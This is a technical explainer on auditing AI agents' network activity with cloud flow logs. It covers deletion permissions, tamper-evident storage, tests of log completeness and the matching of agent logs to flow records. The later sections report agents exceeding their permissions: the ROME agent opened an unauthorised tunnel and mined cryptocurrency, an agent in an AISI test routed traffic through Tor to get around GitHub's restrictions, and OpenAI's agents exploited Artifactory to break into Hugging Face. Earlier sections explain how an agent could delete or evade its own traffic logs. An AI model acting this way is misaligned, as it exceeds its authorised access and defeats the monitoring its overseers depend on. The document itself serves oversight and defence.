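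A quick test is to find the oldest surviving record for the machine. If it dates from 8 December, the lack of a record from 1 December does not show whether the upload happened.

The record of whether flow logging was on can expire before the flow logs do. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes an unalterable record of changes in the customer's account that covers the past 90 days in each region. An auditor starting in April 2027 could still have the flow records from 1 December but could no longer use that history to check whether someone had turned logging off that morning. Customers who keep flow logs for a year should keep their CloudTrail records for at least as long.

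### Who can delete a flow log?

AWS's *Work with flow logs* explains that deleting a flow log stops new records, sometimes after several minutes, but leaves the existing ones in place. Azure works the same way. Removing the stored records requires access to the storage as well.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to delete the flow log | `ec2:DeleteFlowLogs` | `networkmanagement.vpcflowlogsconfigs.delete`, or permission to edit the subnet for older configurations | `Microsoft.Network/networkWatchers/flowLogs/delete` |
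| Who has it | Users to whom an administrator grants it | Network Management Admins, among others | Owners, Contributors and Network Contributors |
| Where the deletion should appear | CloudTrail | Admin Activity audit logs | Activity Log |

The names of the AWS and Google Cloud permissions come from ManageEngine, which sells monitoring software, and from Google Cloud's API reference page *Method*. Microsoft lists the Azure permission and the roles.

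The Azure roles deserve the most attention because a customer might well make an agent a Network Contributor so that it can manage networks, and the role would also let it delete the logs of its own traffic. A custom role can leave that permission out. It should also leave out permission to change flow logs, because pausing a log or editing its filter can also keep traffic from being recorded. It should not include permission to delete Network Watcher, the Azure service that runs flow logs, either. Microsoft warns that deleting it permanently removes its historical data for the region.

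Deleting a flow log should leave a record in the cloud provider's audit log. AWS says CloudTrail captures every call to the EC2 API, which is used to manage flow logs. Google Cloud's *Virtual Private Cloud audit logging* lists deleting a firewall rule as an Admin Activity event. Turning off flow logging for a subnet is a similar change, so it should appear in the same kind of log. Microsoft recommends sending Azure's Activity Log to separate storage, where it can show who created, changed or deleted flow logs.

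Customers can set up alerts for these events. Elastic's *AWS VPC Flow Logs Deletion* describes a ready-made rule that detects when someone deletes AWS flow logs, as attackers may do to hide their activity. Some alerts will be harmless, such as when a log is deleted soon after a new one is created for the same resource. A deletion with no replacement is more suspicious.

### Keeping stored records intact

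The providers' guides to managing flow logs don't describe a signature or checksum that would reveal a changed or missing file. AWS offers such a check as an option for CloudTrail files, so a customer can verify the record of a deletion more easily than the flow records.

Customers can check files themselves by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, soon after each file arrives and storing the hash in another account. If someone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the stored one. A list of expected files helps find missing ones. Azure, for example, writes one file per hour for each network interface, so a missing hour from a machine that is always busy needs an explanation.

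Write-once storage prevents damage to the logs instead of revealing it afterward. On Google Cloud, a customer can export flow logs to a storage bucket and set a retention policy. According to the security company Trend Micro, attempts to delete or overwrite a file then fail until the retention period ends. Once the policy is locked, nobody can remove it or shorten the retention period, including an administrator or an intruder who has taken over the project. Amazon's equivalent is S3 Object Lock, and Azure's is immutable storage.

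The lock is permanent. Once it is set, the customer can't delete the files or the bucket until the retention period ends, according to Tenable's security recommendation *Ensure That Retention Policies on Cloud Storage Buckets Used for Exporting Logs*. It makes sense to try the policy unlocked first and estimate the storage cost. Azure customers should also test whether a lock interferes with Azure's additions to each hour's file, or copy each file to locked storage once the hour is over.

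Write-once storage protects only the records that reach it. If AWS skips a record or an administrator turns off the flow log, the records in the bucket will be incomplete.

### Testing the log with known traffic

Checking every setting may still not reveal why records are missing. Crofton's Azure flow logs produced no files, even though Crofton had confirmed that logging was on, the storage keys hadn't changed and the account had no network restrictions. The services involved were unsupported. Making a few test connections from them and searching for the records would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the log.

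An auditor can test whether the flow log misses connections by running a small program on the agent's machine. The program connects at known times to a server that the auditor controls and sends known amounts of data. The server keeps its own list of what arrived, and the auditor counts how many of those connections appear in the flow log.

The server's list shows whether a missing flow record is a logging failure. If a test connection reached the server but has no flow record, the log is incomplete. If it never arrived, the cause is instead that the program stopped or the network failed. This distinction matters because an agent with administrator rights could interfere with the program.

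The tests should resemble the traffic in question. A 12 MB test shows whether the log would record the upload but is weak evidence of whether it would record a 20-packet connection. A test connection blocked by a firewall rule shows whether the log includes rejected traffic. If the agent can use more than one route out of the network, each route needs its own tests.

AWS is more likely to reach a capacity limit when traffic is heavy, and Google Cloud samples fewer packets when the host is busy, so a test at night may make the logs look more complete than they are at busier times. Making one test connection a minute, all day, would cover both busy and quiet periods. It would also put a test on either side of any event, so that a gap in the log shows up as a run of missing test records.

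If all 100 test connections appear, the true share that the log misses is probably below 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 out of 300, the limit is about 1 percent. (This assumes that losses are independent. Outages tend to remove many records together, so the tests closest to 12:03 count for more than the daily total.)

On Google Cloud, the same test can be used to estimate the primary sampling rate, which the log does not record. Suppose the auditor makes 100 test connections of 20 outgoing packets each, the log has outgoing records for 9 of them, and the secondary rate is 50 percent. Solving the formula for p gives about 1 percent, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 2 percent. The auditor can then use that rate to calculate how likely the log was to miss a connection of any other size from that machine at about that time.

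Any claim that something didn't happen should include the test result. For the upload, an auditor on AWS might write: "The log for the agent's interface has no record of traffic to 203.0.113.5 between 12:00 and 12:10. It has no SKIPDATA lines for that period, and it recorded all 300 of that day's 12 MB test uploads." That is good evidence that the file didn't leave through that interface. On Google Cloud, an auditor looking for a much smaller transfer might write: "The log has no record of a 20-packet connection to 203.0.113.5, but it recorded only 9 of 100 test connections of that size." A reader of the second statement would know not to rely on the missing record.

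## What can addresses, ports and byte counts establish about what an agent did?

An agent that uploads a 12 MB file usually does other things in the same few minutes. Suppose the agent is fixing a bug on a machine whose AWS flow log uses one-minute intervals that start on the minute. The values in this example are made up.

| What the agent does | Time | Destination | Records | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
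| Makes thirty calls to its model over one connection | 12:00:05 to 12:04:50 | 198.51.100.10, port 443 | 10 | 2.1 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Clones a code repository | 12:00:40 to 12:00:52 | 198.51.100.20, port 443 | 2 | 0.8 MB | 45 MB |
| Installs a software package | 12:01:30 to 12:01:34 | 192.0.2.30, port 443 | 2 | 0.1 MB | 6 MB |
| Reads credentials from the metadata service | 12:03:02 | 169.254.169.254 | None | - | - |
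| Uploads the file | 12:03:10 to 12:03:50 | 203.0.113.5, port 443 | 2 | 12.5 MB | 0.2 MB |
| Looks up four host names | Before each connection | Amazon's DNS server | None | - | - |

The model connection stays open through five intervals, so it has five records in each direction. The package comes from a content delivery network, which keeps copies of many companies' files on shared servers. AWS leaves the credential read and the lookups out of its flow logs by design. The logs also have no record of what the agent did only on the machine, such as opening the 12 MB file.

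An auditor who has only the log doesn't see the first column. The sixteen records contain four outside addresses, all on port 443. The counts help a little to distinguish them. Packets from the code host average nearly 1,500 bytes, which is typical of a large download. Packets from the model's API average about 185 bytes, because the model's answers arrive in small pieces as it writes them. That pattern fits a conversation with a language model, but also other services that send many short messages.

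The next table tests eight claims an auditor might want to make. The claims refer to "the machine" instead of "the agent" because the records don't identify the program.

| Claim | Do the records support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The machine contacted 203.0.113.5 | Supported | Accepted traffic went both ways |
| It contacted `files.example.com` | Suggested at most | Records have addresses but no host names |
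| It sent more than it received | Supported for the upload | 12.5 MB went out and 0.2 MB came back |
| It sent this particular file | Not supported | Other content could produce the same counts |
| The request succeeded | Not supported | The server's answer is encrypted |
| It made thirty calls to the model | Not supported | AWS adds together all the calls in each interval |
| It was refused | Supported only for a firewall's refusal | Other refusals look like ordinary traffic |
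| It meant to send the data | Not supported | Packet headers contain no reasons |

The first and third claims are well supported. The server's 230,000 bytes of replies are about the size of 4,250 acknowledgements, and TCP would have stalled early if nothing had acknowledged the data. So the log is good evidence that about 12 MB of content reached 203.0.113.5, or a device answering on its behalf. The third claim is true only of that connection, though. Over the whole session, the machine sent 15.5 MB and received about 53 MB.

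### Many websites behind one address

In August 2022, unrelated websites went offline in Austria after a court ordered internet providers there to block certain IP addresses. Those addresses also served thousands of other sites. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) describes how the company, which runs a large content delivery network, traced the problem to the order. Malwarebytes' *The pitfalls of blocking IP addresses* (2022) quotes Cloudflare as saying that the websites and services behind a single address were "in some cases numbering into the millions".

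Cloudflare deliberately puts many services behind one address. *The Ties that un-Bind* (Fayed, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) argues that addresses are usually tied too tightly to the services behind them, and proposes loosening those ties. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, Cloudflare has used this approach since June 2020 to serve more than 20 million host names and services from one address. Cloudflare says customers on its Free, Pro and Business plans can't get an address of their own.

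Newer figures come from a Stanford study covered by the trade news site PPC Land. One address in that study, 198.185.159.144, belongs to the website builder Squarespace and serves close to 9.8 million domains, more than any other address. The top ten addresses together serve over 80 million, or about 21 percent of the domains counted.

Most websites can share an address even when most addresses host only one site. In data from early 2019, *Assessing the Privacy Benefits of Domain Name Encryption* (2019) found that about 70 percent of the addresses observed hosted only one domain, but an auditor needs to know what share of websites have an address to themselves. If seven addresses host one site each and three host a thousand each, 70 percent of the addresses are unshared, yet 99.8 percent of the sites share one. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) also warns against confusing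 these two measures, and found as many as 382,000 domains on one address.

How much the auditor can learn from an address therefore depends on who runs it. PPC Land reports that the median Squarespace address hosts three domains and the median Wix address four, while Amazon, Cloudflare and Google Cloud put thousands on each. The auditor can probably name the site if 203.0.113.5 is a small company's own server, but if the address belongs to a large content network, the record could match any of thousands of sites.

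An administrator who permits 192.0.2.30 so that agents can fetch packages also permits whatever else that network serves from the address, which could include a site that an attacker set up last week. Package downloads and traffic to the attacker's site would have the same address and port.

In Microsoft's sample log, a machine connects to port 443 at 104.16.218.84, an address in a range that Cloudflare uses. It sends 2,217 bytes and receives 32,466 over about five seconds. It could be receiving a web page, a small software update or a response from a company's API, and nothing in the record makes one more likely than the others.

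A client usually sends the host name of the site unencrypted while setting up an encrypted connection. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that some monitoring tools copy this name into their flow records, and that a newer privacy extension, Encrypted ClientHello, can hide it. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure flow logs have no field for the name, so the auditor's best source for it is usually the DNS query log.

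Port numbers also don't prove which protocol was used. As with SSH and port 22, AWS labels a blocked attempt to reach port 3389 as RDP, the protocol for controlling a Windows computer remotely, although the firewall stopped it before either side could send any RDP messages. A program designed to hide its traffic would probably use port 443, since most firewalls allow it and people expect its contents to be unreadable.

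### What 12.5 million bytes could be

A total of 12.5 million bytes is what AWS should record for a 12 MB file. It is also what AWS should record for these:

| What the agent sent | Content on the network |
|---|---|
| A 12 MB archive, once | 12 MB |
| A 60 MB spreadsheet, compressed to a fifth of its size | 12 MB |
| A 9 MB image in base64, a text encoding that adds a third | 12 MB |
| A 6 MB file, twice, because the server rejected the first attempt | 12 MB |

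Lost packets make the total even less exact. If TCP has to resend 2 percent of the upload, the recorded byte count rises by about 250,000, and no default field separates the resent bytes from the originals. An interrupted transfer has a bigger effect, because if the connection breaks halfway and the agent starts again from the beginning, the two attempts add up to nearly 19 million bytes.

Byte counts are more useful for ruling things out. The agent's machine sent only 2.1 MB to the model's API and less than 1 MB to the code host, so it can't have sent a whole 12 MB compressed archive to either one. This works only for large files, since a password would fit easily into any of the four connections.

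It also doesn't help much when the agent uses a permitted service. Suppose the agent had instead pushed the file to a repository on the code host. The record would show 12.5 million bytes going to 198.51.100.20, the address from which the agent had just cloned the project. The direction of the traffic would distinguish the push from the clone, but developers' tools push code routinely. The record would not show whether the repository belonged to the agent's owner or to a stranger, because the web address that identifies the repository is inside the encrypted connection.

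### Success, refusal and intent

Web servers answer each request with a status code, such as 201 for a file they have stored or 403 for a request they refuse. Either answer takes up a few hundred encrypted bytes. A server can accept all 12 MB, check the sender's permissions only then, and throw the file away. The flow records would look the same as for a successful upload. (The data would still have left the machine, which may be all the auditor cares about.)

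A very small byte count can indicate that a connection carried no complete web request. In Microsoft's sample log, a machine connects three times to port 443 at 40.74.146.17. The first two connections each sent 705 bytes and received 4,569, while the third sent 134 and received 108. Setting up encryption normally takes more data than that before the client can send a request, so the third connection almost certainly didn't contain a complete one. The identical counts on the first two suggest that a program made the same request twice.

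On AWS, an auditor can't count the thirty model calls, because they share a connection. With Google Cloud's five-second intervals, the auditor could look for bursts of activity, since the calls average about ten seconds apart. But an answer that takes eight seconds to arrive spans two or three intervals, and calls in quick succession look like one burst, so the count would be an estimate.

A REJECT record on AWS normally means that the customer's own firewall rules refused the traffic. If a website turns down a login or the model declines to help, the traffic is still recorded as accepted. If the agent's software blocks a tool call before it runs, the call produces no traffic. The absence of REJECT records is therefore evidence only about the firewall.

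The two records don't establish the intent behind the upload. The user may have asked for it, the agent may have followed a hidden instruction in a web page, or a backup script may have had a bug. Repeated attempts come closest to evidence of purpose. If a machine tries five blocked routes to the same outside address and then succeeds on a sixth, that suggests a deliberate effort to get through, though a program that retries automatically would also do this.

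Even simpler facts often need more than one record. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 break-ins from published reports and identified the log entries needed to establish each of the attacker's actions. With every type of log available, 70.1 percent of the actions that the logs could establish needed at least two entries. For example, one entry might show that a process with a certain ID created a file, and an investigator would need another to learn which program had that ID. Similarly, to attribute the upload to a program, the auditor has to match the flow record with something recorded on the machine.

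### Can traffic patterns reveal what encryption hides?

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its length or timing. Researchers have used both to learn about conversations with language models. Chatbots usually send each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it, so longer tokens make larger packets. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises the work of Weiss and colleagues, who used packet sizes to reconstruct 27 percent of responses and infer the topic of 53 percent.

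In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out people asking about one sensitive subject. They used a model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For every answer, they recorded the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets. They trained classifiers on 80 of the 100 versions, keeping the rest for testing.

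The paper's main measure combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the paper's table, the best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives the threshold as 98 percent, but only 12 models in the table exceed that. Packet sizes contributed most to the scores. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100 percent using only sizes and 64 percent using only timings.

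McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well a classifier would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target subject. For 17 models, they projected that it could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. They acknowledge that this extrapolates far beyond their data. For four models, the share of correct alarms falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the classifier has to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce the 10.5 percent figure, so "100 percent" probably means no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. The true false alarm rate could still be one in 1,000, which would produce ten false alarms for every target conversation.

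OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed answers. In McDonald and Bar Or's test of a Microsoft-hosted model, padding lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.

All of this depends on the sequence of packets, and a flow record has only their sum. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran an experiment that shows how much the difference matters. They recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and trained a classifier to tell which model had answered. Then they repeated the training with only one kind of measurement at a time:

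| What the classifier could use | Correct model |
|---|---|
| All 168 measurements | 95.7% |
| Bursts, meaning runs of packets in the same direction | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% |
| Rate | 47.8% |
| Volume and direction | 30.2% |
| Random guessing | 10.0% |

Volume and direction are the closest to what a flow record contains. In a separate test, a classifier given the total size of the response scored 23.1 percent. These results are better than guessing but far too weak to rely on. Classification from a real flow log would probably be worse, because the researchers told the classifier where each exchange began and ended, and a flow log would not separate the agent's thirty calls, which share one connection.

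Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to identify the work that teams of AI agents were doing, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts or writing reports. Their classifier chose among ten kinds of task and was right about 85 percent of the time when it used every measurement. Accuracy fell to between 54 and 59 percent when the researchers removed all measurements related to size and volume. With traffic from just one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5 or 78 percent, depending on how the team was organised. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, so the results may not carry over to commercial services.

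In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated users of 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, and made 7,311 recordings of the traffic on the user's side. Their system, AgentPrint, cut each recording into 1,800 equal slices and counted the packets and bytes in each. It identified the right agent with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. In a 90-second conversation, each slice lasts a twentieth of a second. Flow logs would divide the same conversation into about 18 intervals at Google Cloud's default setting, and two or three at AWS's shortest.

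*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) identifies web agents at the websites they visit, using how the client sets up encryption, the headers of its web requests and its behaviour in the browser. A flow log records only one of the paper's signals, timing, and only roughly.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard et al., 2025) examines agents that answer a question by reading many web pages. These agents visited 70 to 140 domains per question, and the list of domains was often enough to work out what the user had asked. By the researchers' own similarity measure, their attack recovered over 73 percent of the prompt's functional and domain knowledge. The attack still worked when they hid 40 percent of the visits.

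The attack uses domain names and the order and timing of visits. A flow log records addresses and approximate times, and a DNS query log can supply many of the names. An auditor with both logs could plausibly tell that an agent spent the morning researching a particular illness or a competitor's products. With the flow log alone, the auditor couldn't identify many of the sites, because they share IP addresses with other sites.

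The other methods require someone to set up packet capture, such as traffic mirroring, before the agent runs. Even then, the result is a best guess from a list of known possibilities. None of these classifiers could confirm that the upload contained a particular file.

### Scans, large transfers and known bad addresses

Flow records are much better at revealing activity that shows in the pattern of connections. A port scan, the standard example, tries one port after another to find out which services a machine offers. *Network Traffic Anomalies Detection and Identification with Flow Monitoring* (2010) describes the resulting traffic as many flows of two or three packets each, between the same two addresses but to different ports. Counting those flows is enough to detect the scan, even if the traffic is encrypted.

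In *Multivariate Big Data Analysis for Intrusion Detection* (2019), a statistical method flagged a two-minute period in a provider's flow records. A search based on its diagnosis returned 436,000 of the period's 1.2 million flows. All but 80 belonged to the anomaly, in which an internal machine was trying all 65,535 UDP ports on another computer. The result shows how precisely the search isolated the scan once the method had pointed to it, but not how often the method would find an unknown attack.

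A scan this large would still show up in Google Cloud's flow logs despite sampling. If each port gets one packet, a median host would sample about 5,200 of those packets, and one of the busiest hosts about 85. Even 85 is an unusual number of ports for one machine to try.

Blocked attempts can reveal a scan too. Microsoft's sample log has six denied connections to one machine within 0.6 seconds. They came from four outside addresses, and each was to a different high-numbered port. If an agent's machine made similar attempts on the company's other servers, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the agent was doing, even without seeing the packet contents.

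The upload would also stand out because it makes up about 80 percent of everything the machine sent in those five minutes, and the machine sent the server 54 times as much data as it received back. A simple rule that flags large outgoing transfers to new addresses would catch it. But that rule would also flag a legitimate backup to a new supplier, and would miss an agent that sent the file in small pieces over a week.

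Lists of known bad addresses are useful in the same limited way. If 203.0.113.5 is on a list of servers that criminals use to collect stolen data, a 12 MB upload there needs urgent attention. But a match is weaker evidence when many services share the address. A listed address on a large content network could trigger an alarm every time an agent installs a package, just as the Austrian court took down the wrong websites because they shared addresses with its targets.

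Automatic detectors learn to recognise attacks from labelled flow records, often with excellent published scores. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a survey by El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), cites systems with accuracies of 97 percent, 98.4 percent and nearly 100 percent, and explains why such figures are hard to trust. Many researchers shuffle the records before splitting them into training and test sets, so the detector learns from traffic recorded after the attacks it is tested on. Some widely used datasets have wrong labels, or keep attacks and normal traffic artificially apart in time. When researchers test in time order, on a different network or with realistic proportions of attacks, performance drops substantially.

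Because attacks are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a network's million daily flows are malicious. A detector that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless flows will produce about 1,100 alarms a day, of which about 9 percent are real.

El Mahdaouy and colleagues argue that detectors should consider many flows together, because a single flow from an attack often looks harmless. For instance, malware may contact its operator every few minutes, and only the regularity of those connections is suspicious. Such a detector could misclassify an agent's normal work as an attack. An agent may call its model's API at regular intervals for hours, or contact a hundred unfamiliar websites in a few minutes to answer one question. Two of the most widely used datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, predate today's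 agents, so they give a detector no examples of this traffic labelled as normal.

An agent with a narrow job may not need a trained detector. The bug-fixing agent should contact only its model's API, the code host and the package network, and should send a few megabytes in a session. An auditor can list these destinations and this volume in advance, then check the log for anything else. The upload shows up as a new address and about four times the usual outgoing volume. A research agent that visits a hundred sites per question has no short list of expected destinations, so a new address means very little.

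## How do flow records and an agent's own log check each other?

Nobody can list a research agent's hundred destinations in advance, but the agent's own log should name each site it visits. An auditor can compare that log with the flow records, which may show connections missing from it. The log can also supply the host names, commands and tasks that flow records lack.

### The matching procedure

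1. List the network actions in the agent's log, with the time, host name, port and amount of data for each.
2. Find the address that each host name had at the time.
3. Widen each time to allow for the flow log's interval and timestamp error.
4. Look for flow records with the same address and port and roughly the right number of bytes.
5. Sort whatever is left over on either side.

The list should include commands that use the network indirectly, such as a package installation or a test suite.

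For the second step, the DNS query log is a better source than looking up the name today, which may give a different address from the one the agent used. If the resolver answered from its cache and logged nothing, an earlier query from another machine in the VPC should show the cached answer. Some download tools also print the address they connect to, so the agent's log may contain it, though that evidence isn't independent of the agent.

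In a case from 2026, Irregular, which builds security tests for AI models, invented a target company for one test, and the name turned out to match a real domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models attacked the real domain. An agent's log could contain the same company name in both cases. The address in a flow record would distinguish them, because the simulated company was on Irregular's own network and the real one was on the internet.

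The margin for the third step depends on the cloud. With AWS's one-minute intervals, a minute on either side is enough, so the auditor would look for the 12:03:10 to 12:03:50 upload in records from 12:02:10 to 12:04:50. With ten-minute intervals, about eleven minutes is safer. On Google Cloud and Azure, a few seconds should usually be enough to cover differences between clocks. If every connection seems to happen four minutes after its log entry, the machine's clock was probably wrong, and the auditor can correct for that and match again.

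Allowing a wider time margin when matching log entries to flow records makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose a machine makes 12 short connections an hour to a code host, at random times, and the agent's log contains a false entry for another. There is a 33 percent chance that a real connection started within a minute of the false entry. With a margin of five seconds each way, the chance is about 3 percent.

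Before matching, the auditor should keep only the records from the machine's own interface and group them into connections. One connection can account for many logged actions. When comparing sizes, the auditor should allow a few percent for headers and resent packets on AWS and Azure, and add the sampling error to that margin on Google Cloud.

### Matching the bug-fixing session

The bug-fixing session produced sixteen AWS records, which group into four connections. To illustrate what comparing the logs can reveal, suppose the agent's log also has an entry for reading a documentation page, and the flow log has one more connection, to 198.51.100.77.

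| Entry in the agent's log | Time | Address | Size from the agent's log | Size in the flow log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty calls to the model | 12:00:05 to 12:04:50 | 198.51.100.10 | 2.0 MB sent | 2.1 MB sent |
| Clone a repository | 12:00:40 | 198.51.100.20 | 43.5 MB received | 45 MB received |
| Install a package | 12:01:30 | 192.0.2.30 | 5.8 MB received | 6 MB received |
| Read a documentation page | 12:02:15 | 192.0.2.44 | 80 KB received | No record |
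| Upload the file | 12:03:10 | 203.0.113.5 | 12.0 MB sent | 12.5 MB sent |
| No entry | 12:04:20 | 198.51.100.77 | - | 9 KB sent, 160 KB received |

Four of the five entries match. Headers account for most of the difference in size.

Two of the sizes are easy to get wrong. Git reports the size of the cloned repository as 41.5 MiB, which is 43.5 million bytes because a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes. The total for the model calls is harder to calculate because many agents resend the whole conversation with every call. If the conversation grows steadily from 4 KB to 130 KB over thirty calls, the average call sends 67 KB and the total is about 2.0 MB. An auditor who counted each message once would expect 130 KB and might conclude that the agent had sent nearly 2 MB without logging it.

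A match shows that the two records are consistent, but it doesn't rule out extra data that fits within the auditor's margin of error. If the auditor accepts any size within 5 percent of the expected 12.5 MB, the upload's connection could carry another 600 KB unnoticed. On a median Google Cloud host, where the sampling error is about 8 percent, it could carry nearly 1 MB.

### Traffic with no logged action

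The connection at 12:04:20 could have come from a background update, another program or agent that shares the interface, or an action the agent didn't log.

The auditor can start with the hours before the session. If the machine made similar connections at 10:04 and 11:04, before the agent started, an hourly background job is the likely cause. Running an identical machine without an agent for a day gives a fuller list of background traffic. The DNS query log may also contain a lookup from a second or two before the connection that helps identify its cause, such as one for an update server. If several agents share the interface, the auditor should also check the other agents' logs for the connection.

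The auditor can next check which commands were running at the time. Suppose the agent ran the project's tests from 12:04:12 to 12:04:35. One of those tests may have contacted an outside service, in which case the agent's log would show the command but not the connection. The auditor could run the same tests on a separate machine to see whether the connection appears again.

Even if none of this explains the connection, that doesn't prove the agent concealed something, because its software may not log every kind of action. The connection sent 9 KB, which is too little for a second copy of the file but enough for a password.

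Checking every unexplained connection takes a lot of work and finds few real incidents. Irregular reports that incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If 2 percent of 10,000 runs left unexplained traffic, an evaluator would have 200 runs to review and could expect to find at most one incident. A list of known background traffic that accounted for nine-tenths of those runs would leave 20 to review. Irregular also says that most monitoring tools flag the attacks its tests are supposed to include, so a general-purpose alarm would do little to narrow the search.

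### Logged actions with no traffic

The agent's log has an entry for the documentation page, but the flow log has no record of a connection to 192.0.2.44.

| Explanation | How it could have happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded path | The tool that fetches pages runs on the model company's servers | The tool's settings |
| Cached answer | The tool returned a copy of the page that it had saved earlier | The tool's cache and earlier log entries |
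| Missed flow | AWS lost the record, or Google Cloud sampled none of the packets | SKIPDATA lines on AWS, or the estimated sampling rate on Google Cloud |
| False entry | The request failed before it left the machine, or the model claimed to have read a page it never requested | Whether the agent's log contains the page's text |

On Google Cloud, the auditor can estimate the chance that a flow was missed. Fetching an 80 KB page might take 90 packets, counting both directions. With a secondary sampling rate of 100 percent, the chance that Google Cloud samples none of them is under 0.1 percent on a median host but about 37 percent on a host at the 90th percentile. A missing record would therefore be strong evidence against a direct fetch on the median host but weak evidence on the 90th-percentile host.

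On AWS, the auditor should first exclude any metadata service reads in the agent's log from the comparison, since flow logs never record them and they could look like false entries.

When an auditor suspects that a log entry is false, it matters whether the agent's software or the model wrote it. The software normally records a tool call and its output as the tool runs. If the output contains 80 KB of text that matches the real page, something fetched that page, though possibly not this machine at 12:02. The model's statement that it checked the documentation is much weaker evidence.

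Anthropic ran into a related problem when its first account of the July incidents relied on the models' stated reasoning to conclude that they believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The transcripts were still useful for establishing which actions the models took.

### From firewall alerts to an agent's commands

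A team training an agent called ROME made this kind of comparison after a security alert. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the model's technical report, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and traces of the agent's training episodes. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs contained the tool calls and commands that had led to the connections.

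The agent had opened an unauthorised remote-access connection to an outside address and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts hadn't asked for either, and the tasks didn't require them.

| Question | Firewall alerts | Agent's traces and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Did suspicious traffic leave the training servers, and when? | Yes, with timestamps | Only if someone already knew what to look for |
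| Was an intruder responsible? | Couldn't tell | The agent had started the actions itself |
| Which training episode was it? | Couldn't tell | Identified by matching the times |
| Had anyone asked for it? | Couldn't tell | The prompts contained no such request |

*Let It Flow* does not report how many alerts matched or how many episodes ran code without setting off an alert. An agent in this kind of training presumably runs code in most episodes, so some alerts would coincide with code execution by chance. The commands in the model's logs are therefore stronger evidence than the timing. The timing mainly helped the team find the right logs, which was difficult because the team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once.

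A firewall raises an alert when traffic breaks one of its rules, and some firewalls also inspect the contents of packets. A flow log, by contrast, includes ordinary permitted traffic and doesn't label any of it suspicious. In the ROME case, flow records could have supplied addresses and byte counts for the flagged connections and shown others that the firewall had let pass. But they wouldn't have alerted anyone unless somebody had searched them or set up a detector to do so.

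### When traffic takes another route

When an agent sends its traffic through an intermediary, its own log can name one destination while the flow log shows another, leaving an unmatched entry in each.

This could have happened in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system on 28 July 2026 through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began examining the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, across 10 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub.

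AISI attributes the alert to general security monitoring and doesn't mention flow logs. A flow record of the Tor traffic would normally contain the address of the first Tor relay, not GitHub's, so an auditor couldn't use the address to match it to the GitHub visit in the agent's log. Similar times and sizes would suggest that the record and the log entry belonged together, and public lists of Tor relays could help confirm it.

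The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a direct connection to GitHub wouldn't have looked unusual. The agent triggered the alert only when it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

In AISI's later study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the test and analysed its behaviour and reasoning. They found that it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. Flow records couldn't show what the model believed, but a completed connection to GitHub's public address would have been good evidence that the machine was on the real internet.

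A shared internal service can also hide a destination. OpenAI's technical report on a separate incident in July 2026 describes agents that had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an internal service, Artifactory. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

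A flow log would show each agent's machine connecting to Artifactory's private address, just as it would during a normal package installation. Artifactory's connection to the outside would appear separately, at its own interface. Many agents used the same Artifactory account, so the account name in Artifactory's log wouldn't have distinguished them either.

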